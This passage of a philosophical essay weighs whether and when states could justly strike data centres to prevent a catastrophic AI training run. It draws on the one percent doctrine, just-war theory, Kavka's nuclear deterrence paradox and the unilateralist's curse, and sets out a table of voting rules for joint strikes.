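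A government could instead follow a strict rule of always choosing the option least likely to end in catastrophe. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends proofs by the philosopher Martin Peterson that such precautionary rules conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. The strict rule is hard to accept because, if there were no risk of war, a government following it would kill thousands of people in a data centre to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Kavka's rule avoids this because it applies only when the difference in probability is more than trivial.

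### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials were discussing reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine.

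Treating a 1% chance as a certainty exaggerates the danger a hundredfold. A 1% chance of a bomb that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, which justifies a great deal of police work but not a war that kills 100,000. The same applies to striking a data centre. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a strike would cut that risk by a tenth, and a nuclear war would kill about a quarter of humanity. The strike then prevents more expected deaths than it causes only if its chance of starting that war is below 0.4%. A government that treated the 1% as a certainty would accept a chance of up to 40%.

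Critics often cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the doctrine in practice. The American government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Search teams later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. By then Iraq was at war, and more than 100,000 civilians eventually died in the violence.

But a rule against acting on small probabilities would not have stopped the invasion of Iraq, because American intelligence agencies had expressed high confidence in their main conclusions about its weapons. Giving inspectors more time might have stopped it. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for almost four months and had found no stockpiles, and their head, Hans Blix, wanted several more months. A government alarmed by a data centre should demand an inspection before it attacks, and give the inspectors time to finish.

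Pearl Harbor is the usual example of the danger of waiting too long. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses the attack as its case study, weighs the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed ones. In its model, no alarm is truly false, "only premature". People who expect AI to kill everyone can likewise say, after each training run that turns out to be harmless, that their warning was only premature.

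A claim that an AI project was dangerous would be even harder to refute after a strike than the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators could search Iraq for the weapons, but nobody could tell from the ruins of a data centre what the finished AI would have done. A government that had bombed a harmless project might never learn of its mistake, and could repeat it.

### What just-war theory asks of a strike

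Just-war theory, the tradition of argument about when war is permissible, requires more than a favourable balance of expected benefits over harms. One traditional requirement is that the threat be imminent. In 1841 the American statesman Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that will finish in three months leaves time to deliberate and to choose between means.

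Michael Walzer set a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. An AI project could meet the last two conditions, but its owner may intend no harm. A defender of the strike could answer that intentions matter less when the danger is an accident, just as a fire brigade may pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire from spreading. But the brigade is responding to a fire it can see, while the danger from the AI project is speculative.

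A strike must also be necessary and a last resort. It is a last resort only if talks, sanctions and sabotage have failed, and to be necessary it must also be likely to succeed. In an open race, a strike could fail the necessity condition even after every alternative had failed, because another developer would soon build the same system.

In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that an attack on a military target can amount to murder if it recklessly kills civilians out of proportion to its aim. He also condemned small nuclear attacks because they could lead to an all-out war. In a review of the book, *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), Lackey accepted the first argument but not the second. He wrote that an act that makes mass murder more likely is not itself mass murder, though the risk still carries moral weight. By this reasoning, the possibility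 that a conventional raid that kills 50 engineers might start a nuclear war doesn't automatically make the raid wrong, but the attacker has to weigh that possibility by how likely it is.

Lackey also complained that Kenny dwelt on how terrible nuclear war would be and said too little about its probability. When Lackey disagreed with someone's estimate, he preferred to argue at length that it was false rather than say that nobody could know. Likewise, a sceptic about AI who thinks 10% is far too high should say why and offer a lower figure.

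The last test is proper authority. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so none of them is likely to face an approved strike on its soil. The Council could approve a strike on North Korea if no permanent member vetoed it.

Most strikes on a data centre would fail at least one of these tests, usually imminence. A strike on the last forbidden site under a widely adopted ban, after a refused inspection, comes closest to passing. A superpower bombing its competitor would fall far short, as would a government acting on a danger it considers 1% likely.

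### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A threat may be justified even when carrying it out would not be. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the attackers and keep them from dominating the world, but it would be wrong because it would also kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. Kavka still thinks it right to form the intention, because doing so will very probably mean that nobody dies. The paradox is that a rational and moral leader can't form it, because nobody can sincerely intend to do something they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do.

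The earlier example of a standing threat against an AI project has the same form. The threat was worth making, but once the other state had defied it, a strike would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. Kavka's argument would support making such a threat only if it were very likely to work, so it doesn't support an ultimatum that a superpower would almost certainly reject.

Kenny objected that deterrence requires everyone in the chain of command, not just the leader, to be willing to carry out a massacre, and he thought it horrible to make that willingness the mark of a good serviceman. Pilots on a conventional raid have to be willing to do much less. Only the leaders who send them would have to be willing to risk a massacre.

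### When any one state can act

The more states that are able to strike, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that a strike is unnecessary, and that each of ten states independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is

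1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The state that acts will tend to be the one that has most overestimated the danger. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" advises a state deciding whether to act to treat the restraint of others as evidence. A government that is alone in wanting to bomb a data centre should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake.

Requiring several states to agree makes a mistaken strike much less likely, but it can also block a strike that is needed. The table assumes that when a strike is needed, each of the ten states has a 70% chance of recognising this.

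| States that must agree | Chance of a strike when none is needed | Chance of a strike when one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 85% |
| All 10 | one in 10 billion | 3% |

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines voting rules for deterrence in similar terms. As with a medical test, a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. In this example, a majority rule keeps both kinds of error low, while requiring unanimity would make the threat almost empty.

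The real benefit would be smaller because states don't make their mistakes independently. Before the Iraq war, several Western intelligence services wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, partly because they shared sources. If all ten states relied on the same report, and it had a 10% chance of being wrong, requiring all ten to agree would leave the chance of a mistaken strike at 10%. Allies may also vote with the state that protects them, whatever they believe. Requiring agreement helps most when the states have separate evidence and some of them distrust each other, as the United States and China do.

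MIRI's draft agreement lets any member attack first and face a review later. This leaves the unilateralist's curse in place, because the member that most overestimates the danger of a training run is the one most likely to attack. The agreement could reduce the risk of a mistaken strike by requiring several members to examine the evidence independently and approve the strike in advance. That would also partly answer the objection that a few frightened governments have no right to risk everyone's lives.

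The curse applies to building superintelligence as well as to bombing data centres. If ten states each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging their own project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous project is also 65%. A state that trains a superintelligence despite a ban is trusting its own judgement over nearly everyone else's, so it has the same reason to suspect it is mistaken as a government acting alone to bomb it.
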